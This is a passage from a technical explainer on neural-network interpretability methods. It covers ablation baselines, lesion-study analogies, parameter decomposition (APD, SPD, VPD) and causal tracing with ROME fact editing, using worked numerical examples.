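*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that these problems bias interpretability research in predictable ways. Most methods change one component at a time and keep those that affect the output by more than some threshold. Such a search would miss both paths in the redundant network if it measured only the answer. In the preemption network, a search that measures direct effects would find h1, but no search would find h2 without removing h1 first. Behaviours that a network implements redundantly would seem to have fewer causes than they do.

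His other argument is that counterfactual dependence isn't transitive. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker lives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have lived if there had been no boulder. Removing h1 from the preemption network has the same structure. The removal switches h2 on, and the output of 2 then depends on h2, but the output would also have been 2 with h1 in place. So a diagram with arrows from one component to a second, and from the second to the output, doesn't establish that the first affects the output.

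If every component in an explanation had to affect the output, the explanation would leave out steps that help to explain that output. Mueller studied how a small language model continues numbered lists. An earlier diagram of this behaviour included a component that promotes the next number, but showed nothing feeding into it. He measured effects on that component instead of on the final output, and found a chain of earlier components that detect individual numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences.

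One could reply that real effects come in degrees. In the redundant network, deleting one path halves z from 4 to 2, so measuring z reveals both paths. Mueller answers that researchers usually apply a threshold eventually, which brings the problem back. He concedes that nobody has yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each component can be detected. His case is therefore strongest for backups, which researchers have observed, and more speculative for exact redundancy.

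He recommends adding signals as well as removing them. In the redundant network, if we delete both paths and then restore either one, the answer changes from "no" to "yes". This tests whether a path is sufficient, and it finds both paths, which single deletions miss.

### Zero, mean and resampled values

The obvious way to delete a weight is to set it to zero, but a researcher can also remove a path and add its average contribution back as a bias. In the three-path network, path 1 contributes 0, 2 and 4 on the inputs −1, 1 and 2, an average of 2. If we delete its outgoing weight and add a bias of 2 to the output, z is 2 on all three inputs, which is 2 too high on the first, correct on the second and 2 too low on the third. Deleting the weight without adding the bias makes z zero on all three inputs.

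Replacing the path's contribution with its mean removes its information about this particular input but keeps its usual level, whereas replacing it with zero removes both. Resampling replaces the contribution with its value on a randomly chosen input, here 0, 2 or 4, so it also keeps the usual spread.

Ahmad and colleagues put all three methods on one scale. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one, so that the midpoint m is 2. For a replacement value v, they define the dose

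λ = 2(m − v) / Δ,

where Δ is the neuron's value on the other statement minus its value on this one. A dose of 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 swaps in the other statement's value.

| Replacement v | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 (the mean) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | −2 | 2 |

Setting this neuron to zero reverses its signal at double strength on the true statement and doubles it on the false one, rather than removing it. Setting it to the mean works well here because the mean is halfway between the two values. In real data the midpoint varies from pair to pair, so using the mean leaves some signal or reverses it. With resampling, the resulting signal depends on which prompt is randomly chosen.

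The choice also affects how much self-repair a researcher observes. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small model, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens on which the head helped most. Normalisation amplified the remaining activations on about 91% of these tokens after resampling, 99% after using the mean and 100% after zeroing. For another head, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been helping. They recommend either avoiding zeroing, which changes the size of the activations most, or holding the normalisation fixed.

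Replacing activations with their mean can create a state that no input produces. Mueller gives the example of two neurons whose joint values always lie on a circle and whose mean is the centre. Like other replacement values, the mean can push activations outside their normal range, which makes it harder to tell what the result shows about the intact network.

The right replacement value depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to delete a weight permanently to make the model smaller needs to know what happens when it is set to zero, even if the resulting activations are unusual. The mean or resampling is usually better for measuring how much the output relies on the information a path carries about the current input.

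### Deleting transistors from a microprocessor

Even a well-specified deletion can lead to a bad explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a machine that people already understand, a simulated MOS 6502, which is a processor from early home computers with 3,510 transistors. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. Removing one of the rest sometimes stopped only one game.

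The transistors implement simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and a game fails if it uses an operation that the deleted transistor supports. If deleting a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, the transistor is necessary for starting that game on this processor. That does not make Donkey Kong its function, because another game, or a later stage of the same game, might use the same operation. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that such a transistor is a "Donkey Kong transistor". The 1,565 deletions without effect also do not show that those transistors are useless, since the three games may not use them while starting.

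*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes a similar point with a story in which a researcher studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She correctly finds that the video card is necessary for the display, but still has no idea how the computer works.

*Methods matter* describes a stricter standard, the double dissociation, which neuroscientists use when they study lesions (damage to parts of the brain). In a double dissociation, damage to one area impairs function A but not function B, while damage to another area impairs B but not A. This rules out the explanation that one task is simply harder than the other. It would not have prevented the mistake about the processor. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong and another whose removal stops only Space Invaders form a double dissociation, but the processor has no part devoted to either game.

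A better defence of lesion studies is that they separate mental abilities into component functions. According to *From Action to Cognition*, this has been their main contribution, rather than finding specialised places in the brain. If damage can remove one ability and spare another, the two do not depend on exactly the same parts, wherever those parts are. By that standard, the processor experiment correctly shows that starting the three games involves partly different operations, and the only mistake is to name those operations after the games.

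Defenders also accept limits on when a part can be called "necessary". *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* notes that different brain systems can produce the same behaviour, so there may be no area that is both necessary and sufficient for it. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* argues that researchers can still sometimes infer necessity, for example when the effect of the damage does not change over time or differ between individuals. A trained network meets the first condition, because its weights stay fixed after a deletion unless someone retrains it. The second is harder to meet, because a deletion that breaks one network may do nothing to another that computes the same function.

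Jonas and Kording think that deletion could have told them more if they had isolated a single function, such as by having the processor repeat one arithmetic operation. The sentences about Mary and John are roughly an equivalent test for a language model, since completing them takes little more than copying the right name. Because the task is so narrow, it is reasonable to conclude that the three heads help to copy names. But the small change in the margin after deleting them, 0.28 out of 2.57, would still be a poor measure of how much they normally contribute.

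## Splitting parameters into causally important components

The result of a deletion experiment depends on which parts of the network the researcher deletes. Weights, neurons and attention heads are convenient choices because they appear in the network's code, but training doesn't guarantee that each one does a single job. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for finding better units. These methods express a network's parameters as a sum of vectors, called parameter components, such that the network needs only a few components on any given input and would work equally well without the rest.

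### Why single weights may be the wrong units

Suppose a layer's weight matrix M has rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), and its input activations are always multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1). Deleting either non-zero weight changes the output for both kinds of input, so both weights seem to be involved in everything the layer does.

However, M is also the sum of the rank-one pieces P, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and Q, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

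| Activations | Output of M | Output without P | Output without Q | Output without the top-left weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (0, −2) |

P alone produces the output for activations like (1, 1), and Q alone produces it for activations like (1, −1). Every weight is the sum of an entry from P and an entry from Q. The top-left weight is 1 + 1, and even the top-right weight of 0 is 1 − 1. If the activations were always multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the individual weights would be the better units, so the best decomposition can't be found from the matrix alone.

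Components can also make sense of weights that cancel, such as the 3 and −3 in the three-path network. We can write that network's outgoing weights as

(2, 3, −3) = (2, 0, 0) + (0, 3, −3)

The component (0, 3, −3) contributes nothing on any input, so we can delete any fraction of it without changing the output.

### From APD to VPD

The earliest of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Each component is a vector with one number for every parameter in the network. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much every component matters, keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones, and trains them to reproduce the original output by themselves. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three problems with APD. A hundred components take a hundred times the memory of the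 network. Researchers have to choose in advance how many components to keep, and APD works only for a narrow range of settings. Gradients often fail to predict the effect of deleting a component.

Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), uses rank-one pieces of single matrices, which take far less memory. It learns to predict how much of each piece one can delete, instead of relying on gradients, and tests the prediction by deleting random amounts. SPD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including some that APD had struggled with. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted SPD to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The adapted method recovered the expected two-step computation in a toy transformer that continues repeated sequences, and found pieces of GPT-2 Small that correspond to concepts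 such as golf and basketball.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It is abbreviated VPD because APD was already taken. VPD uses both random deletions and deletions that an optimiser has chosen to do as much damage as possible. They applied it to a whole language model, although a small one.

### How VPD works

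VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each U_cV_cᵀ is a rank-one subcomponent that adds U_c(V_c·a) to the layer's output for incoming activations a. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for networks that perform more operations than they have dimensions. The remainder Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the subcomponents and Δ sum exactly to W. Researchers can group subcomponents from different matrices into larger components, but Bushnaq and colleagues rarely found this necessary.

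A separate neural network then uses the model's activations to predict a causal importance g, between 0 and 1, for every subcomponent at every token. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay intact. If g is 0.3, it can shrink to 30% of its size but no further. If g is 0, deleting any fraction of it should leave the model's output unchanged. The remainder always has an importance of 0.

To test these predictions, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

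m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a number between 0 and 1. The mask therefore lies in the interval [g, 1]. For g = 0.3, setting r to 0, 0.5 and 1 gives masks of 0.3, 0.65 and 1. Adding up the masked subcomponents and the masked remainder gives a new matrix W′, and the masked reconstruction loss compares the model's output with W′ to its original output:

L_masked-recon = (1/B) Σ_b D( f(x_b | W¹, …, Wᴸ), f(x_b | W′¹, …, W′ᴸ) )

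B is the number of inputs in a batch, L is the number of matrices, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same.

Ideally, this loss would be small for every permitted choice of masks, but there are infinitely many, so VPD samples them in two ways. Random masks use values of r drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Adversarial masks come from an optimiser that adjusts r step by step to make the loss as large as possible. Random masks can easily miss a harmful combination. For example, if the output changes only when ten particular subcomponents of importance 0 all lose more than half their size, only about one random mask in 1,024 will reveal this.

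Marking every subcomponent as fully important would make the reconstruction nearly perfect, so VPD also penalises importance:

L_importance-minimality = (1/BT) Σ_b Σ_t Σ_l Σ_c |g|ᵖ

The sums run over inputs, tokens, matrices and subcomponents, and T is the number of tokens per input. The exponent p starts at 2 and falls to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.5 contributes 0.25 to the sum at the start and about 0.76 at the end, so the penalty gradually becomes more like a count of the subcomponents in use.

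The full training objective is a weighted sum of five losses:

L_VPD = β₁L_adversarial-recon + β₂L_stochastic-recon + β₃L_importance-minimality + β₄L_frequency-minimality + β₅L_Delta-L2

The first two are the masked reconstruction loss under adversarial and random masks. The last is the average squared entry of the remainder, which keeps Δ small. The frequency loss is included because one rank-one matrix can sometimes carry out two unrelated computations. Suppose one subcomponent is important on four tokens out of eight, and we could split it into two that are important on two tokens each. Leaving out the division by the number of tokens, which both losses include, the importance penalty adds up to 4 either way. The frequency loss multiplies each subcomponent's total importance s by log₂(1 + s), which gives 4·log₂5 ≈ 9.3 without the split and 2·2·log₂3 ≈ 6.3 with it, so it favours the split.

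### What every subset must reproduce

The causal criterion behind the masks is strict. For a given input, every subset of components that includes all the causally important ones must reproduce the network's output. Because masks can also be partial, the exact condition is

f(x | W′(r)) ≈ f(x | W) for every r between 0 and 1,

where r now stands for the full list of values, one for each component.

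A weaker and more common test deletes all the unimportant components at once by setting every r to 0. If we treat the three outgoing weights of the three-path network as separate components, path 1 alone gives the correct output of 2 at x = 1, so we can mark only path 1 as important under the weaker test. We can't do so under the strict criterion, because paths 1 and 2 together give 5. Under the strict criterion, all three weights count as important unless we group the last two into one component, (0, 3, −3).

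Bushnaq and colleagues use a lookup table to show what can go wrong with the weaker test. Each input in the dataset gets its own component, which produces the right output for that input and is marked as important only for that input. One more component, marked as unimportant for every input, makes the components sum to the network's parameters. Deleting all the components marked as unimportant for an input still gives the right output, but one could build this decomposition without looking inside the network.

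For example, let a network compute z = wx + b, with w = 2 and b = 0, and let the dataset contain the inputs 1 and 2. The component A = (0, 2) has a weight of 0 and a bias of 2, so it matches the network's output for x = 1. The component B = (0, 4) matches it for x = 2. The remaining component is C = (2, −6), and the three add up to the network's parameters, (2, 0).

| Components kept at x = 1 | w | b | z | Correct? |
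|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| A and B | 0 | 6 | 6 | No |
| A and C | 2 | −4 | −2 | No |
| A, B and C | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |

According to this decomposition, the network stores the answers 2 and 4 as constants, when it actually doubles its input. The weaker test doesn't detect this error because it checks only the first row of the table. The strict criterion requires all four rows to be correct, so it rules out the decomposition.

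The strict criterion also lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs. Suppose the components in S₁ explain the output on x₁ and those in S₂ explain the output on x₂. Their union contains every component that is important on x₁, so it must give the right output on x₁, and the same holds for x₂. Researchers can keep adding inputs until the explanation covers a whole task. In the lookup table, the union of A and B outputs 6 for both inputs.

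A milder version of the same failure is common in transcoders, substitutes that learn to imitate a layer's output using only a few of their many simple units at a time. A transcoder with more units available often replaces a general unit with several narrower ones. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the number of units transcoders used grew roughly in proportion to the number available. When they gave VPD between half and four times its usual number of subcomponents, it used between 6,500 and 7,000 every time.

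### Two acceptable answers in a redundant network

In the redundant network, z = 2h1 + 2h2, and the answer is "yes" when z is at least 1. Suppose we measure only this answer, at x = 1, and treat each path's outgoing weight as a component that is either important or not.

If neither path is important, we can delete both under the criterion, which gives z = 0 and the answer "no". At least one path therefore has to be important. Marking path 1 is enough, because z is 2 with path 1 alone and 4 with both paths, and the answer is "yes" in both cases. Marking only path 2 works equally well. Marking both also satisfies the criterion but doubles the importance penalty, so the result should be one important path, though neither the criterion nor the penalty determines which.

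With partial importances g₁ and g₂, the lowest possible output is 2g₁ + 2g₂, so the answer is preserved as long as g₁ and g₂ add up to at least 0.5. When p is 2, giving each path an importance of 0.25 produces a penalty of 0.125, while giving one path the full 0.5 produces a penalty of 0.25. When p is 0.4, the penalties are about 1.15 for sharing and 0.76 for using one path. As p falls during training, the split with the lowest penalty therefore changes from equal sharing to a single path, and small chance differences in training could determine which path that is.

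If we measure z itself, both paths are fully important, because shrinking either one changes z. VPD compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which is closer to measuring z than to measuring a yes-or-no answer, so exact ties like this one may be rare. But when a network has redundant mechanisms, a fraction of them may be enough to recreate its behaviour, so the decomposition could omit the rest. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) raise this concern in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* and say that the problem remains open for decompositions of whole models too.

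### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They excluded the matrices that convert between tokens and activations, leaving 24 matrices with about 28 million parameters. VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still alive at the end, meaning that each had an average importance above one in a million. On average, the model used about 205 (2.1%) of the live subcomponents at each token.

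Many subcomponents have recognisable roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to verbs like "is". The results also support the view that obvious units, such as attention heads, can be the wrong ones to study. One subcomponent in the query weights and one in the key weights account for much of one layer's attention to the previous token, and both have substantial weights in several heads.

The table shows how well the model predicts text with different masks and without the remainder. Lower losses are better. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

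| Masks | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Keep every subcomponent | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Keep only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Keep only those with g above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Use g itself as the mask | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Keep only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 is larger than it looks, because the original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The important subcomponents reproduce most of what the model does but miss many of the finer improvements it learned later.

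Adversarial masks are a harder test. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Vigouroux and Sharkey describe a partial model with a divergence of about 0.6 as behaving similarly to the original, and treat values of 2 or more as a collapse. An optimiser can therefore ruin the output by deleting only subcomponents that VPD marked as unimportant. Read literally, the strict criterion fails for this model, though it holds approximately for random deletions and weak adversarial ones.

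The adversarial training still made a difference, because without it an optimiser could find masks that made the output worse than random guessing. The researchers' announcement, *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argues that this casts doubt on most other methods for finding the parts of a network behind a behaviour, since they delete parts at random or look for the largest set they can delete without changing the output. This is a reasonable worry, but a method that hasn't been tested adversarially might still pass such a test.

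### The comparison with transcoders

When each method used its standard training objective, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. But VPD is trained to match the model's final output, while transcoders are normally trained to match a layer's output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also trained transcoders to match the final output, and VPD's overall advantage disappeared. With 16 active units per layer, transcoders that received the original model's activations in both training and testing increased the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

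The transcoders did much worse when the test conditions changed. Those trained on the original activations increased the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when each one received activations that earlier transcoders had already altered. VPD increased the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every version of the test. Although VPD is not generally the most accurate substitute for the original model, its accuracy depends less on the test conditions. That matters for causal claims, which are about what happens when something changes.

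### What "causally important" means

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a subcomponent with an importance of 1 as one that cannot be ablated without affecting the output, but the criterion does not guarantee this. In the redundant network, we can mark path 1 as important and still delete it without changing the answer, because path 2 remains. VPD would not detect this, since a subcomponent with g = 1 always has a mask of 1 and so is never deleted in training. The only sign that the model needs such a subcomponent is that the importance penalty failed to lower its g.

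The important components are therefore a small set that is sufficient for the output whichever other components are present. This differs from the but-for test, under which neither path caused the "yes", and from the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, under which the two paths together are the cause. It also means a dormant backup counts as unimportant, because it does nothing while the main component is in place.

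Testing whether an important subcomponent is necessary requires deleting it separately, which Bushnaq and colleagues did in some cases. In one example, the model had to close an angle bracket and gave the right symbol a probability of 0.547. Deleting one of two subcomponents singled out by their analysis lowered the probability to 0.158, deleting the other lowered it to 0.243, and deleting both lowered it to 0.046. These drops are much better evidence of necessity than a high value of g.

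Importance is also different from local activity. A subcomponent may respond strongly to the activations at its layer but have an importance of 0 because later layers suppress its effect. The researchers therefore measure activity separately, as V·a multiplied by the length of U.

Another complication is that g is predicted by a network. This network has eight layers, and its published dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model under study. The masks test its predictions, so this does not make them wrong. But the number of important subcomponents depends partly on how heavily the researchers chose to penalise importance. If the penalty is too weak, too many subcomponents count as important, and if it is too strong, the reconstruction fails. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a future version could let users vary this trade-off after training,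 to choose between a short, rough description and a longer, more accurate one.

### Whether zero is a baseline

Bushnaq and colleagues' method, VPD, uses zero as a baseline in activation space. Deleting the subcomponent UVᵀ has exactly the same effect as setting the number V·a to zero, and partial masks move V·a part of the way there. They say, however, that VPD, unlike activation patching, avoids the need to choose a baseline because it works on parameters.

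Whether we delete a subcomponent or replace its activation with the mean can change which components count as important. Suppose that V·a is 9, 10 and 11 on three inputs, and that the later layers need a value of about 10 but small differences don't affect their output. Deleting the subcomponent changes the output on all three inputs, so it counts as important on each. Replacing V·a with its mean of 10 doesn't change the output, so the subcomponent counts as unimportant. The model needs these weights to produce a value near 10, but they give the later layers no useful information about which of the three inputs the model received.

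A defender of VPD could reply that zero is the natural choice for parameters. Components add up to the full set of parameters, so multiplying one by zero removes it from the sum and always leaves a possible setting of the original network's weights. This is a good reason to use zero for asking which weights a network could do without. But in a layer with biases, replacing V·a with its mean also gives a possible setting, since it is equivalent to deleting the subcomponent and adding 10U to the biases.

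The difference could matter in practice for subcomponents that are nearly always in use. For example, the two that help the model look at the previous token are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. Comparing zero with the mean would show how much of their importance comes from a constant contribution and how much from information about the particular text.

### How much robustness to require

Complete robustness to adversarial masks may be too strict a requirement. Suppose a model contains 100 circuits that it is not using on a given input. Half of them each add 0.01 to some value and the other half each subtract 0.01, so together they contribute nothing. An optimiser could raise the value by 0.5 by deleting only the circuits that subtract, but most people would still say the model was not using these circuits.

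For this reason, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate the decomposition by applying the same adversarial masks to every input in a batch, so that the optimiser has to find flaws that affect many inputs. The collapse after 160 steps happened under this restriction, with a batch of 128 texts, which makes it harder to blame on noise in a single input. They think much greater robustness is achievable, but say they have no fully satisfying account of how much is necessary. They suggest requiring robustness to the deletions that someone might want to perform, on the inputs that person cares about.

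This is sensible for an engineer with a particular edit in mind. But it weakens the argument about combining explanations, which requires every subset containing the important components to work. If only some of these subsets work, someone who combines a thousand explanations has to check that their union is one that does.

### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs to study how subcomponents work together. Each arrow has a number that estimates how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a particular prompt. The researchers acknowledge that these graphs do not explain the model's computation, because nobody can calculate the output from the graph alone. A computational graph would also give the function that determines each value from the values before it.

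Two functions, z = 2·ReLU(x) and z = x², illustrate the difference. If we measure attribution as the gradient multiplied by the input, both functions give 2 at x = 1, so their attribution graphs are the same at that input. But at x = 3, the first outputs 6 and the second outputs 9. Gradients can also miss an influence altogether. At x = −1, the gradient of 2·ReLU(x) is zero, but raising x to 1 would raise the output from 0 to 2.

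The graphs also leave out a lot. For the angled bracket, a graph with 14 subcomponents shows the main routes to the answer, but the full graph is far more complicated. Attribution graphs are therefore most useful for choosing which deletions to try next.

Describing the full computation would also require a way to tell whether each part is simple. VPD limits subcomponents to rank one and penalises those that are important too often. Bushnaq and colleagues treat both as stand-ins for simplicity and say that no principled, general measure exists yet. A computation can still be complicated when few weights are important, since a list of those weights does not describe what the nonlinear steps do with them.

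### Other decompositions and outside tests

Several decompositions can score equally well on the losses. The outgoing weights of the three-path network also split into (0, 5, −3) and (2, −2, 0). Since the three hidden units are always equal, (0, 5, −3) produces the whole output and (2, −2, 0) contributes nothing on any input. This split satisfies the strict criterion as well as the earlier one did, but path 1 now appears only in the component that has no effect on the output.

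Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good sets of components instead of a single correct one. They repeated VPD with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was 0.48 for the U vectors and 0.52 for the V vectors. Untrained subcomponents scored about 0.13, and one standard kind of transcoder scored 0.81.

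*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) is more critical of VPD. It also assumes that a weight matrix generally has many possible decompositions. The paper applies VPD to one matrix in each of three larger models and compares it with its own method, which ties each component to a feature of the model's activations. For each component, a language model read four texts on which the component was active and one text from another component, and had to pick the odd one out. On a matrix from Google's Gemma-2-2B, it was right 20% of the time for VPD, the same as guessing, and 62% of the time for the paper's method. VPD's components also overlapped much more in the tokens on which they were active, scoring 0.44 compared with 0.03.

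These results seriously challenge the idea that VPD is ready for larger models, but they come from the developers of a competing method, and VPD is sensitive to several settings that researchers have to tune for each model. The test also measures whether a component's texts have something obvious in common, not whether the model needs the component. Cao and colleagues dropped VPD's ablation losses because they found these had mixed or negative effects. Their method trains components to reproduce the output of a single matrix, so its components may be easier to interpret, but its training doesn't enforce the strict criterion.

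Vigouroux and Sharkey report more encouraging results from a version of VPD that decomposes only what a model uses on chosen inputs, though Sharkey also worked on VPD itself. They used the same four-layer model and two short Python prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Two runs with different seeds agreed closely, especially on the V vectors. Decomposing the model on both prompts together gave 77 subcomponents, 69 of which strongly matched a subcomponent from decomposing it on at least one of the prompts alone.

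They also show why importance depends on the range of inputs. When they trained a decomposition only on the two prompts, it reproduced the outputs, but deleting its components had large side effects on other text. A few prompts produce only a small part of the model's possible activations, so training on them does not determine how the components should respond to the rest. Their method avoids this by also training on ordinary text, where the remainder is always kept.

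VPD may be unable to separate some circuits. In the discussion below *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter worried that VPD relies on components mattering for only a few tokens, while the circuits most worth understanding, such as those behind deliberate deception, might be active much more often. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find a component that is used almost everywhere, as it did for the previous token, but conceded that it would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token, or two circuits that the model always used together.

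## Whether a successful edit shows what a parameter does

Researchers who think they have found the weights behind a behaviour often test this by editing those weights. If the behaviour changes as intended, they infer that it was located there. This inference holds only if no edit elsewhere would have worked as well.

In the three-path network, this premise is false. Suppose we want to raise z from 2 to 5 at x = 1. We can change the outgoing weight of h1 from 2 to 5, which gives 5 + 3 − 3 = 5, or delete path 3, which gives 2 + 3 = 5. Both edits turn the network into 5·ReLU(x), so they agree on every input. If the first edit showed that the original answer came from path 1, the second would equally show that it came from path 3, which contributed −3 to it.

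Each edit establishes a causal claim. For example, raising the outgoing weight of h1 from 2 to 5 raises z by 3 at x = 1 if the other weights stay fixed. But that claim compares the trained value with a new one, while the claim that the weight stores the answer is about what the trained value contributed.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, combined a search for the location of facts with a method for rewriting them. They studied GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Their search method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

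1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers record its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens that name the subject, so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but reset one activation to its clean value.

The effect of that activation is the probability of the correct answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of the effect at this token came from MLP layers, which process each token position separately. Their effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues hypothesised that MLP layers in the middle of the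 network recall facts about the subject.

They then tested this hypothesis with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). ROME treats one MLP matrix W as a memory that turns a key vector k, which represents the subject, into a value vector Wk, which represents facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, an optimiser searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output. ROME then changes the matrix so that the subject's key k\* produces v\*:

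Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it reduces interference with other memories. For example, suppose C is the identity matrix, W has rows (3, 1) and (2, 2), and k\* = (1, 1). W maps k\* to (4, 4). If we want (6, 4) instead, then Λ = (2, 0)/2 = (1, 0), and the new matrix has rows (4, 2) and (2, 2). It maps k\* to (6, 4) and still maps the perpendicular key (1, −1) to (2, 0).

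Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they built. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with other wordings. For similar subjects whose answers should have stayed the same, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. On average, edits worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, roughly where the researchers had found the largest effects by tracing. They took this to confirm that these layers store the facts.

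However, the formula works for any matrix W, whatever W did before the edit, as long as k\* is not zero. The optimiser also finds a v\* that the later layers turn into "Paris". A successful edit therefore shows that later layers can use a fact inserted at this point, but not that W originally supplied "Seattle". Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one of these layers does not show that the fact was originally stored there.

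### Whether tracing predicts where to edit

Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit for each fact. They pointed out that successful edits at a suggested location do not show whether edits elsewhere would make the same change.

They used GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they used tracing to reset five adjacent layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability this restored. They then edited the fact with ROME at nine different layers and calculated a rewrite score, which is the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. For example, a rise from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8 = 0.875.

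If editing works best where the model stores a fact, the rewrite score should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, their correlation was −0.13, and it was near zero at most other layers. The table shows how much of the variation in rewrite scores a regression explained.

| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
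| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The figure of 94.7% may largely reflect the failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and making the model more confident of it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. This left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

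Tracing was most informative when the researchers made the editing task more like tracing, by training the model to give the correct answer even with noise added to the subject. This makes sense because tracing restores an activation on a damaged input to recover the old answer, while an ordinary ROME edit changes a weight so that an intact input produces a new answer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, summarising the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Similarly, engineers can change how much water reaches the sea by damming a river at any of many points, without learning where the river begins. Hase and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with this hypothesis, which is that rearranging a model's layers can badly damage it, suggesting that information must enter at the right point. Meng and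 colleagues, however, had relied on an earlier finding that changing the order of layers makes little difference.

Both sides can accept causal tracing. Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing the role of the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They also note that their tests used short factual prompts and models no larger than GPT-J.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) later reported a similar result for a different kind of model, which starts with a blank answer and fills in its tokens over several steps. The best layers to edit overlapped with those that tracing identified but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers by measuring edits directly.

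They also found that edits at a good location often failed when the new answer had several tokens, such as "Inter Miami". The edits had been optimised only for the state in which the whole answer was blank, but the model also had to continue from partly filled-in answers. Including these states in the optimisation restored much of the performance without changing the location. A failed edit can therefore mislead researchers about location as much as a successful one can.

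### The debate over knowledge neurons

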